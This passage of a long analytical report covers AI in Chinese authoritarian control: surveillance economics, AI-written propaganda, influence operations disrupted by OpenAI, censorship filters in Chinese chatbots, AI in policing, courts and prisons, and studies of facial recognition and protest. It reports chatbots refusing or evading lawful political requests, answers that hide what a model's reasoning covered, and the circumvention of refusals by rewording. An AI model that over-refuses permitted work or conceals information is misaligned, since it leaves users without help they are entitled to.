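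Private messages seem a better source, because people are franker with friends than in public. To see roughly what that frankness would be worth, suppose that in the model of the ruler and the crowd, the ruler could learn from private messages whether the public was really supportive, and the opposition knew this but could not see the messages. A popular ruler would never mobilise. An unpopular ruler who heard cheering would sometimes bluff by doing nothing, and the opposition would sometimes call the bluff.

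Under these assumptions, the moderate ruler mobilises 43 percent of the time, up from 30 percent, and the ruler's chance of falling drops from 30 percent to about 10 percent. The harsh ruler, who used to mobilise every time, now also does so 43 percent of the time, and accepts a 3 percent chance of falling in return for mobilising less often. Both rulers are better off, whereas in Gehlbach and colleagues' 2022 model private knowledge did not raise the ruler's best payoff. Information is worth more to a ruler whose opposition may attack despite the cheering. It could also make a very repressive state less openly violent, since the ruler would no longer have to treat every crowd as a threat.

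AI analysis of private messages can reveal what people think only if they are honest in private, and Gehlbach and colleagues assume that they are not. In their model, rulers and opponents in a repressive state distrust even private conversations with longtime acquaintances. The Stasi's informers were useful only as long as speakers thought they were among friends. Once people know that software reads their chats, they become as guarded there as they are in public.

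A government reveals that it is monitoring people whenever it acts on what it reads. When a WeChat user's joke about immortality disappeared, the user reported it on X. Arrests make the monitoring even more obvious. A ruler who wants information should therefore monitor quietly and punish rarely, while one who wants to instill fear should publicize the surveillance. China's internet regulator has chosen publicity, telling users that "the cyber police are right by your side". The panopticon bluff, in which a state exaggerates how much it can see, also reduces the information it receives, because people who believe they are always watched will reveal very little.

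Some governments may manage both to deter dissent and to learn what people think by treating two groups differently. They can frighten known activists openly and read everyone else's messages without reacting, or react under a pretext, as some rulers already do when they charge opponents with traffic offences. This surveillance would be hard to keep secret in a country where millions of people tell each other which messages failed to arrive.

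The state could also infer people's opinions from what they do rather than what they say, using data on where they go, whom they call, and what they buy and read. This behaviour is harder to fake than speech, and the profiling that Cao and colleagues describe would help to collect the data. But people changed even their reading habits after the PRISM revelations. The software would also need a large sample of people whose real loyalties the government already knew, to learn which habits are associated with disloyalty.

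## Generated propaganda and control over chatbots

LLMs can write propaganda as cheaply as they can read messages. If AI makes both persuasion and surveillance cheaper, rulers who already rely on persuasion have less reason to switch away from it. The size of this effect depends on how much propaganda cost before AI and whether people respond to more of it.

### What fabricated posts cost before AI

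Chinese officials were faking social media posts on a huge scale long before LLMs. Observers suspected the government of using as many as 2 million people to pose as ordinary users, and most journalists assumed that these people argued the government's side in political debates. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, checked this assumption against leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in the southern province of Jiangxi. Local officials had emailed the office their posts as proof of their work, so the emails contained more than 43,000 posts known to be fabricated.

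Nearly all of the writers were government employees. They avoided controversial subjects and rarely argued with critics. Most of their posts praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and the posts came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear unrest. The researchers concluded that the purpose was to change the subject. Extrapolating from Zhanggong, they estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. That estimate could be far off because it assumes that the rest of China resembles one district. The posts are still unusually direct evidence of what officials wrote.

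Writing 448 million posts takes little labour. At a minute per post, it would take about 7.5 million hours, the work of roughly 3,500 full-time employees. At the wages Ryan and colleagues found for junior censors, these employees would cost between $18 million and $36 million a year. An LLM using 300 tokens per post could write all the posts for about $13,000 at the price assumed earlier for reading, or $130,000 at ten times that price.

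AI might save a propaganda department tens of millions of dollars a year, while paying people to read a billion messages a day would cost billions. AI cuts both costs by a similar proportion, but the Chinese government could already afford as much propaganda as it wanted, whereas reading everything was too expensive. Cheap writing matters more to poorer governments. Pan told Truex that influence operations used to require a well-resourced government and that LLMs now let more countries run them.

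### Influence operations with AI

Governments that have AI still employ many people on influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help polishing status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to the reports, one province had 300 operators and others had similar teams. The teams posted on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms, using thousands of accounts, many of them fake. They also used several AI models for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. Most were open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

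Very few people seem to have noticed the foreign posts. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, with fewer than 150 of the posts drawing more than 300 shares or comments. In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the operators apparently went ahead without it. The operators reported that platforms took down almost 200 of their accounts within days. The campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each.

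Harassment may have worked better than publicity. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into angry replies on X and then filed thousands of complaints about those replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account. Operators also spread a fake obituary of another dissident, Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone. According to the user's reports, some targets posted less or gave up entirely. Influence staff did this work, but it is closer to repression than to persuasion because it punishes people for opposing the government.

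A Russian case suggests that most generated posts fail because the accounts posting them have too few followers. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, produced seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 on an account with 827. AI wrote both tweets, so the difference probably came from the size of the audience, which takes years or a lot of money to build.

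OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes Chinese operations that did no better. One group, probably working at a private company with provincial governments as clients, posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Another described its accounts as a "water army" and ordered short comments in bulk. OpenAI put this activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates the spread of influence operations from 1 to 6. OpenAI could not tell why both groups used an American model when the police teams had Chinese ones.

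The operations that reached more people in October 2026 depended on more human work. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes a Russian front called the Social Research Center, which recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These employees, rather than AI, seem to have produced much of the centre's published research. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)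 adds that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, higher than any it had disrupted before.

Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. The comments lacked the audience that editors had given the articles. For both countries, AI made established methods easier but did not replace the people who set up front organisations or persuade editors.

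These cases are a biased sample because OpenAI sees only its own users and would miss a competent operation that ran on local models. The operators may also have exaggerated in their reports to their bosses, though they would be unlikely to understate the number of popular posts if they were trying to impress them.

The low reach is also weak evidence of how well propaganda works at home. Western platforms delete fake accounts, while Chinese platforms must obey the government that runs the accounts. The police reports mentioned millions of posts on Chinese networks, but OpenAI could not measure their effect. A government that controls the platform can put its posts in front of users and remove competing ones, so it does not have to build an audience account by account.

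### Persuasion experiments and the limit of attention

When people do read AI propaganda, it can change what they say they believe. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a 2024 study by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, tested Americans' responses to real foreign propaganda articles and to versions written by GPT-3, an early large language model from 2020. About 24 percent of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original articles and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's versions.

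Conversations with chatbots can also shift opinions about candidates. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris with likely Trump voters before the 2024 US election. The conversations moved these voters about 4 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

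The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructing it on how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Personalising the arguments had a much smaller effect. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which would matter less to a propaganda office than to most other users of AI.

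In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the audience. Pan told Truex that the results may therefore not carry over to ordinary life, where people have many sources of information and little time. Producing more text with AI does not ensure that people will read it. In the OpenAI cases, the generated posts that failed had mostly gone unseen. Pan also pointed out that in a real election every party would use the same tools, so their efforts would compete.

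Pan's point about competition applies less well to dictatorships. A ruler who censors opponents can use persuasive AI while denying it to them, and state media already have viewers. This ruler still has to compete for attention, because people can watch comedies instead of the news. But distraction requires much less of an audience than persuasion does. The writers in Zhanggong only needed their posts to displace other content, even if nobody read them closely or believed them.

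Roberts thinks AI can write very persuasively, but told Truex that research on targeting, which matches messages to individuals, "hasn't shown huge effects". Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also found only a small gain from personalisation. Roberts added that the studies may be too small to detect an effect, and that targeting might matter for a few important people even if it does little on average. A government could then use it to try to calm a handful of organisers, but would need surveillance to identify them.

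Cheap propaganda may also make all propaganda less convincing. Pan noted that people already respond to posts by asking whether AI wrote them, and described a theoretical model in which rational readers learn less when they cannot tell which media to trust. Guriev and Treisman's model raises a similar worry, because in it a show of competence convinces people only if it is expensive to fake. If faking costs nothing, every ruler will do it, and people will learn nothing from the show. Cheap propaganda could therefore hurt a ruler who depends on looking competent, but it would help one who only wants to bury bad news.

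### How China controls its chatbots

A government can avoid competing for attention by controlling the chatbots that people go to for answers. Roberts compared the present to the era when there were only a few television channels, because most people rely on a small number of models. China blocks ChatGPT and regulates the domestic models that people use instead. Pan thinks this centralisation could matter a great deal if people use the same few models both to write and to learn about the world, since whoever controls those models would influence what people write and what they learn.

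China's rules make companies responsible for what their models produce. Rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media, require providers to label generated content and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values" and avoid content that may harm national security. By 2024 the government had approved 188 providers with more than 600 million users, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues.

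Companies cannot meet these rules through training alone, because a model's wording varies each time it answers, and even a harmless question may produce a forbidden answer. So they also add filters around the model. Ablove and colleagues located these filters in March 2025 by decrypting the traffic between their own browser and five Chinese chatbots. They asked the chatbots 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each.

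A chatbot service could block a question immediately. If the question passed, the service might search the web, and some services blocked the exchange at that point. Another filter could withdraw the answer while it was appearing on the screen. When asked who leads China, Qwen named Xi Jinping, but the service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content.

| Chatbot (company) | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Where most blocks happened |
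|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 186 | The answer (79%) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 | The answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 88 | The answer (62%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | The question (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | The question (89%) |

All five companies answer to the same regulator, yet Baidu's chatbot blocked 13 times as many questions as ByteDance's. The rules let companies decide what counts as harmful, and they evidently decide very differently. Filters on questions were consistent, and four of the services always blocked the Chinese versions of "What does 'May 35th' mean?", a coded reference to the Tiananmen massacre of June 4, 1989. Filters on answers were erratic, and only 29 of the 349 questions they caught had the same result in all five attempts.

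This kind of censorship can also disrupt harmless tasks. Pan told Truex about asking DeepSeek which section of the Great Wall to visit with relatives. When the conversation reached Mao Zedong, the service deleted the whole chat, including the ticket prices and opening times.

### What chatbots leave out

A chatbot may leave out sensitive material even when it answers a question. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed elsewhere. They compared its final answers with the reasoning it writes out beforehand. R1 gave no answer on only 12 topics. On another 72, its reasoning discussed the topic but its final answer used none of the topic's key words. Answers also tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and public mobilisation. On 20 comparison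 topics with no link to China, R1 never failed to answer or left out the key words in this way.

Word matching is a crude test, because an answer could repeat a topic's name while avoiding everything important about it. Still, DeepSeek at least acknowledged most of these topics, including many that censors had removed from the Chinese internet.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether chatbots restrict the same things as human censors. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only where it took place. Four leading Chinese models refused 86 percent of requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in an invented country. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in a Chinese one.

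The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of requests that involved organising other people, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise in support of the government. This pattern resembles the one King and colleagues found among human censors on Chinese social media.

But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that merely criticised the government, a kind of speech that those censors usually left alone. The models could distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify such requests, the three that complied correctly labelled 95 percent of them as not mobilising anyone. A likely reason for the extra refusals is that companies face punishment for allowing too much but little penalty for blocking too much. As a result, the leadership loses useful criticism.

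In Chinese, the models often avoided the subject without openly refusing, by sending the user to official channels or giving a heavily qualified answer. They did this in 23 percent of political replies, compared with 2 percent in English. The gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was also smaller in Chinese. Evasion is more effective censorship than refusal because users who see an error message can tell that there is something to hide, whereas those who get a bland answer may think they have learned all there is to know. Similarly, many users never connected the slowdown of Google's services to the government.

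Determined users can get around much of this. Liu and colleagues automatically reworded English requests that Chinese models had refused, and got answers to about three quarters of them. People can also download the open-weight models and remove some of the restrictions, which Pan saw as a reason for optimism. Most users will do neither, just as most people in China do not use software to reach blocked websites.

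### Restrictions in models built elsewhere

American models show some of the same restrictions. The four that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar pattern in ten commercial models. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not one criticising the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand. The board posed as a user in Australia, where all of these pamphlets would be legal.

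The board could not determine the cause. Companies may have worried about legal risk in the countries concerned, or the models may have picked up a bias from their training data. A study in *Nature* in May 2026 supports the second explanation for at least some answers. When its researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it replied that the answer depends on how you define democracy. Some of the Chinese text that such models learn from is censored, and some comes from state media.

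The *Nature* researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots in this way, but governments now have a reason to try. Roberts told Truex that Russia has been putting up websites in the hope that AI companies will collect them as training data. Fabricated posts that no one reads could therefore still shape the answers of a model that millions of people consult.

### Whether propaganda replaces surveillance

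So far, governments have mostly used cheap AI-generated text alongside monitoring. The Chinese police teams used AI for both, and the group that ordered comments for its "water army" also asked ChatGPT to help design a monitoring system. Officials must notice trouble early to time a burst of distracting posts, and they must identify dissidents before they can harass them. Better monitoring would therefore make flooding and harassment more effective, so a ruler who buys AI for monitoring has a reason to buy it for generating text, and vice versa.

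Control over chatbots has a better chance of reducing the need for force. In an example from Gehlbach and colleagues' 2022 model, the public believed there was a 30 percent chance that conditions were good, and the government used force 40 percent of the time. If a pro-government chatbot raised that estimate to 40 percent, the government would use force only 20 percent of the time. But the audits of Chinese chatbots measured the chatbots' answers, not whether users' opinion of the government improves, so they don't show whether chatbots have an effect this large.

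A chatbot that persuades its users would also collect information about them. Ablove and colleagues note that many Chinese services require a mainland phone number, which is tied to the owner's identity card. They found that Qwen tagged the questions it answered with labels such as "Politics" and "Censorship", and that DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao sent usage logs to the same network. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep such records, but a government with access to them could see who had asked about Tiananmen, including people who would not dare to post about it.

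## From a flagged message to police action in China

A record of who asked a chatbot about Tiananmen affects nobody until a company or the police act on it. In China, the response to a flagged message can stop at deletion or go as far as prison, and different people decide at each step. Ryan and colleagues studied how AI was used at most of these steps in 2025. They relied heavily on tenders, company websites and state media, which are better evidence of what officials want than of how well the AI works. The table separates systems that officials or outside researchers describe as running from those known only through plans and sales claims.

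| Step | Who decides | AI in use | Planned or advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a message | The platform | Deletes banned material and sends doubtful cases to reviewers | Monitoring platforms for minority languages |
| Identifying a person | The platform and the police | Matches faces to police records | Speech recognition for more than 200 dialects and minority languages |
| Visiting and warning | The police | Traces where people have been | Alerts about crowds and incidents as they form |
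| Detention and arrest | The police, then prosecutors | Rates how dangerous a suspect is | Warnings when "high-risk" Uyghurs travel |
| Prosecution and trial | Prosecutors and judges | Recommends charges and sentences, drafts documents | Drafting judgments in every type of case |
| Prison | Prison officers | Tracks prisoners and reads their faces | Scores for how hard a prisoner is to reform |

### Deletion, identification and a visit

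The platform acts first. Its software deletes banned material within seconds, according to Ryan and colleagues. It can also leave a post online but push it so far down search results and feeds that hardly anyone sees it. Users rarely learn how the platform made its decision, and they have no formal way to appeal.

Most flagged messages probably go no further, because the police could not follow up on all of them. In the earlier example of a billion messages a day, a model that flags one in a thousand produces a million flags. Sending two officers to spend an hour with each writer would occupy about 340,000 officers. AI analysis doesn't shorten these visits, so it can save police time only by helping them choose fewer people to visit.

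Police seldom need AI to identify who wrote a message, since many Chinese accounts are tied to a phone number and an identity card. AI is more useful for finding people in public. In 2020 a police ministry newspaper reported that Hangzhou's "City Brain", a system that pools data from across the city, had matched a passer-by to a known fugitive. Officers arrested the man within 17 minutes. The case was easy because the police already had his face on a list.

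After the White Paper protests, the police had no such list, yet they traced even people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, visited them at home, and warned them not to protest again. This is good evidence that the later steps work, although the police started from a person's presence at a protest rather than from a message.

Roberts told Truex that China has moved toward preventive repression, especially of people with a history of dissent. Pan replied that China was already doing this before LLMs existed, with pervasive cameras and older, manual methods. Generative AI might make it more efficient.

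The best-described attempt to gain that efficiency is the City Brain in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. It tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to waste disposal violations, and in 2021 Western media reported that it had at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023, Baidu won a tender from Zhangjiang, a town in the district, for software that would detect crowds in real time and raise an alarm that the town could pass up to the district. The tender did not specify which crowds should set off the alarm. It also covered illegal parking and street vendors, so a town can buy crowd detection as part of ordinary city management.

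Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its City Brain, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan County, in the north-western province of Gansu, wrote that their system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. DeepSeek had only released R1 in January, so the earliest announcements are very unlikely to describe a tested system. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in these networks is still at an early stage.

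Other claims are more ambitious and less well supported. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patented method that combines sound sensors, cameras and official reports to alert the police as soon as an incident starts to develop. Institutions across China proposed similar systems over the previous year. The speech recognition claim in the table comes from a company executive's talk to police officers in Beijing, which Wang heard while reporting *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*. The executive said the company was working with police in ethnic-minority regions.

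### The monitoring plans that OpenAI found

Some people apparently linked to Chinese government bodies have asked ChatGPT to help plan monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a user who wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The tool would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for what the user called extremist speech, and ethnic, religious and political content. The user said it was for a government client.

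Another user wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people in this category travelled. The proposal did not define the category.

Others tried to investigate particular critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers.

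OpenAI's findings are evidence that people close to the Chinese state were designing these monitoring systems in 2025, though some of them may have been contractors hoping for a sale. OpenAI did not see anyone use ChatGPT to carry out the monitoring, could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used either tool, and did not know what technology the Uyghur model would have run on. It called its findings a limited snapshot because the accounts appeared to be individuals using ChatGPT on their own.

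The Uyghur proposal is plausible partly because it requires little AI. Police already hold the records, and comparing two lists is an old technique. Deciding who counts as high-risk is the difficult part, and an official would have to do that.

Police in Xinjiang already sorted people in this way with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a large database with software that flagged people for investigation. Ryan and colleagues report that errors in early versions caused some people to be wrongly classed as high-risk, and that police had orders to follow the system without question. Officers still made the arrests, but those orders left them little say in whom to arrest.

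### Prosecutors, courts and prisons

Chinese police can detain someone for up to 15 days for a minor public order offence without involving a prosecutor or a court. They normally need a prosecutor's approval to formally arrest someone on a criminal charge, and in Shanghai software helps with that decision. The city's 206 System, built by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek and launched in 2019, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. It checks whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and estimates how dangerous they are.

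This system is better documented than most because two academics studied it from the inside. They confirmed that decisions on detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended, but not what data it used or how accurate it was.

Shanghai's prosecutors have also been training LLMs since 2023, on more than 200,000 legal documents. Their case-handling system recommends charges and sentences and checks the prosecutors' own decisions. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the model would prosecute, or who prefers probation when the model recommends prison, has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official. If the rule does not also apply when a prosecutor is harsher than the model, it makes being lenient more work than being harsh.

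The software probably changes few verdicts. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7 percent of defendants, so a dissident whose case reaches trial has almost no chance either way. The software is more likely to speed cases up. A system that Anhui province launched in April 2025 reportedly cuts prosecutors' review time by 50 to 70 percent in cases of theft, intentional injury, traffic accidents and dangerous driving. Faster work on these routine cases could free prosecutors for political ones. The two kinds of case can also overlap, since Roberts noted that the Chinese state often presents political offences as ordinary crimes.

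Judges have formally kept more control. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered every Chinese court to develop an AI system by 2025, but barred AI from deciding cases. The Shenzhen court's system drafts judgments from key points a judge has confirmed. The court first used it for civil and commercial suits and wants to extend it to all cases.

State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, facial recognition at roll call flagged prisoners who seemed angry, and a psychologist then intervened. Fujian province's prison administration said in 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to profile prisoners based on their communications, family background and risk assessments. The scores in the table come from a commercial product whose vendor claims it can also rate a prisoner's "viciousness".

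### The Ethnic Unity Law

A new law has given these systems a broad offence to detect. China's legislature adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on March 12, 2026 (Wei, 2026), and it took effect on July 1. It bans acts that "undermine ethnic unity or create ethnic division". Amnesty International's *China* (2026) warns that these undefined terms invite arbitrary enforcement.

The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* contrasts it with a 1984 law on ethnic autonomy, which provided for education in minority languages and warned against chauvinism by the Han majority. Article 20 of the new law bars parents from teaching their children ideas harmful to ethnic unity, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Ethnic Unity Law Enforces Mandatory Assimilation*. The sinologist Frank Lehberger told Radio Free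 Asia for *Explained* (2026) that the law makes an existing policy concrete rather than reversing an earlier one.

Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. The law's Article 31, which mentions AI by name, includes a duty to delete and report forbidden content. Article 52 directs local governments to complete their warning systems for ethnic affairs and get better at identifying risks early.

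Lopez and Ottinger nevertheless think that AI is less capable of this policing than most people assume. The models they tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. This is an indirect test, because a censor needs a model that recognises forbidden text, and a model that can write abuse in Kazakh presumably understands some Kazakh. The result may reflect weak safety training in those languages. They also found, more importantly for enforcement, that the state has made progress in building data for minority languages but the commercial models people use have not benefited.

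China's 55 recognised minorities speak hundreds of languages and dialects, according to The Straits Times' *China’s new ethnic unity law legalising cultural ‘erasure’, minorities warn at UN* (2026). Most of the work that Ryan and colleagues found covers only a few of them. The state laboratory at Minzu University has a long-term research goal of building a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". In Tibet, the city of Lhasa announced a project in June 2025 to develop Tibetan models in support of "long-term stability". That September, the regional branch of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan LLM onto Huawei chips, which implies that such a model existed.

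The Chinese state still depends on informers, as the Stasi did, to learn what parents tell their children at home. According to Wikipedia's article *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, citizens may report conduct that undermines ethnic unity, and the law mostly leaves penalties to other legislation.

A government can also benefit from a vague law without enforcing it widely. People who cannot tell what it forbids will avoid the whole subject, and the police can choose whom to make an example of. The breadth of the law is therefore weak evidence that the state needs automation. A count of penalties that began with an automated flag would be much better evidence. In the long run, Mandarin schooling may help the monitors more than any Tibetan-language model, because children who learn to write mainly in Mandarin will write their messages in the language the software handles best.

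### The people who still have to act

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Truex quoted on autocrats' need for people to carry out their orders, Amodei argues that humans often refuse to go beyond a certain point and that machines would not. He imagines AI that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so, and enough armed drones to follow every citizen. A handful of people might then control the drones without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger and thinks this kind of totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China.

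Roberts's narrower point is that machines make a ruler less dependent on monitors with their own motives. A censor might be lazy, or sympathise with the writer. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Shanghai's rule for prosecutors goes further by using a machine to watch the officials themselves.

The Chinese evidence so far supports Roberts's view better than Amodei's. Software now does much of the reading, but police officers still make the visits and arrests, and content analysis does not solve the problem of soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous drones might replace those soldiers, but Amodei acknowledges that even the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous.

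Human reluctance has also been a weaker limit than Amodei's argument suggests. China interned Uyghurs on a mass scale with human officers and guards. Such reluctance may protect the Han majority, who resemble the people sent to arrest them, much better than it protects a minority that the state has portrayed as dangerous.

Even if officers still made every visit, AI could weaken this limit by reducing the number of officers a ruler needs. If software narrowed the million flags a day in the earlier example to 1,000 people worth visiting, the police would need about 340 officers for the visits instead of 340,000. A ruler could choose 340 officers for their loyalty and pay them very well. But the software would have to pick the right 1,000 people, which is difficult when real opponents are rare. The next section covers some evidence on whether Chinese police forces changed their hiring after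 they bought AI.

Officials' own aims still matter when software reads the messages. The patented warning system relies partly on official reports, and Article 52 asks local governments to give warning of trouble in their own areas. Their superiors may blame them for that trouble, so their reports may be distorted. The central leadership could avoid some of this distortion by analysing messages directly. But software trained on officials' past decisions also picks up their habits. The 206 System's developers trained it on historical cases, so it may repeat the biases of earlier police and prosecutors.

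Pan told Truex that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid any false negatives, to the point of mass internment. More accurate software would let them catch as many opponents while detaining fewer harmless people. They could also use it to find the last few opponents they had missed, and officials who are blamed only for misses have more reason to do that. If accuracy did reduce wrongful detentions, Roberts thought there might be less backlash, which would strengthen the surveillance system.

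Local officials can also use these tools for their own purposes, as they did in Henan, where just five people used the health codes to keep a large number of bank customers from travelling. That would once have taken many police officers, any of whom might have objected or told a superior.

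## Measured effects of surveillance on protest in China

The effect of surveillance on protest is hard to measure because local governments buy more surveillance where they expect unrest. A simple comparison would probably find more unrest in cities with more cameras, which could wrongly suggest that the cameras caused it. A few studies of China avoid this problem by using events that the police do not control, or by comparing places that received the same system at different times.

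### Unrest and the purchase of facial recognition

The most detailed study of how surveillance affects protest in China is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines facial recognition. It combines three kinds of data. Its data on unrest come from GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports worldwide. GDELT recorded 9,267 unrest events in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands (such as for aid or a change of leaders) and threats (such as to boycott).

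To measure purchases, the researchers searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by 7,837 companies that make facial recognition systems. These companies won about 28,000 contracts from public security agencies, such as the police and the offices in charge of stability maintenance. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. The researchers also counted the new software that each company registered with the government.

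When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, public security agencies bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Based on the paper's summary figures, roughly 18 more events led to 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so an increase of 18 is rare. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

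Something else, such as rapid growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather as an outside source of unrest. On a day when protests break out in several cities, local weather affects whether one happens in a particular city too. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather measures and their combinations for the best predictors of unrest, and the strongest was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest partly caused by the weather led to even larger purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

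This method works only if weather affects purchases solely through unrest. A flood, for example, might change purchases by damaging a city's economy and altering its budget. The results hold after adjusting for local income and government revenue. Stronger support for the method is that weather did not predict purchases when there was no unrest elsewhere.

After unrest, the police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying facial recognition, local police forces hired significantly fewer people and put a larger share of the new recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol. The article's main text gives the direction of these changes but not their size. Fewer hires do not necessarily mean a smaller force, but the result supports the idea that AI lets a ruler manage with fewer officers on the street.

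Police contracts also funded the development of new software. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, whose purchases can help fund the development of technology that the police use.

### Whether the purchases reduce later unrest

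Beraja and colleagues could not simply check whether unrest fell after a purchase, since unrest tends to continue from one quarter to the next. They asked instead whether weather that favours unrest has less effect in places that already own more police AI. In simplified form, their equation is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather),

where "AI" is the stock of facial recognition contracts that public security agencies had signed by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather would predict. The equation also adjusts for permanent differences between prefectures and for changes that affect the whole country. If AI dampens unrest, c should be negative.

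They estimated b at 0.92 and c at −0.23, so the same weather led to about a quarter less unrest in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI. Weather one standard deviation more favourable than the norm meant about 17 extra events in a prefecture with an average stock of AI and about 13 in one with the larger stock. The estimates for c are statistically significant at the 5 percent level in two of the four versions of the equation and only at the 10 percent level in the other two.

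The equation can also predict unrest in other conditions. The table gives the difference from a typical quarter, in standard deviations:

| Weather | Average stock of police AI | One standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable to unrest | −0.92 | −0.70 |
| Average | 0 | −0.01 |
| Favourable to unrest | +0.92 | +0.68 |

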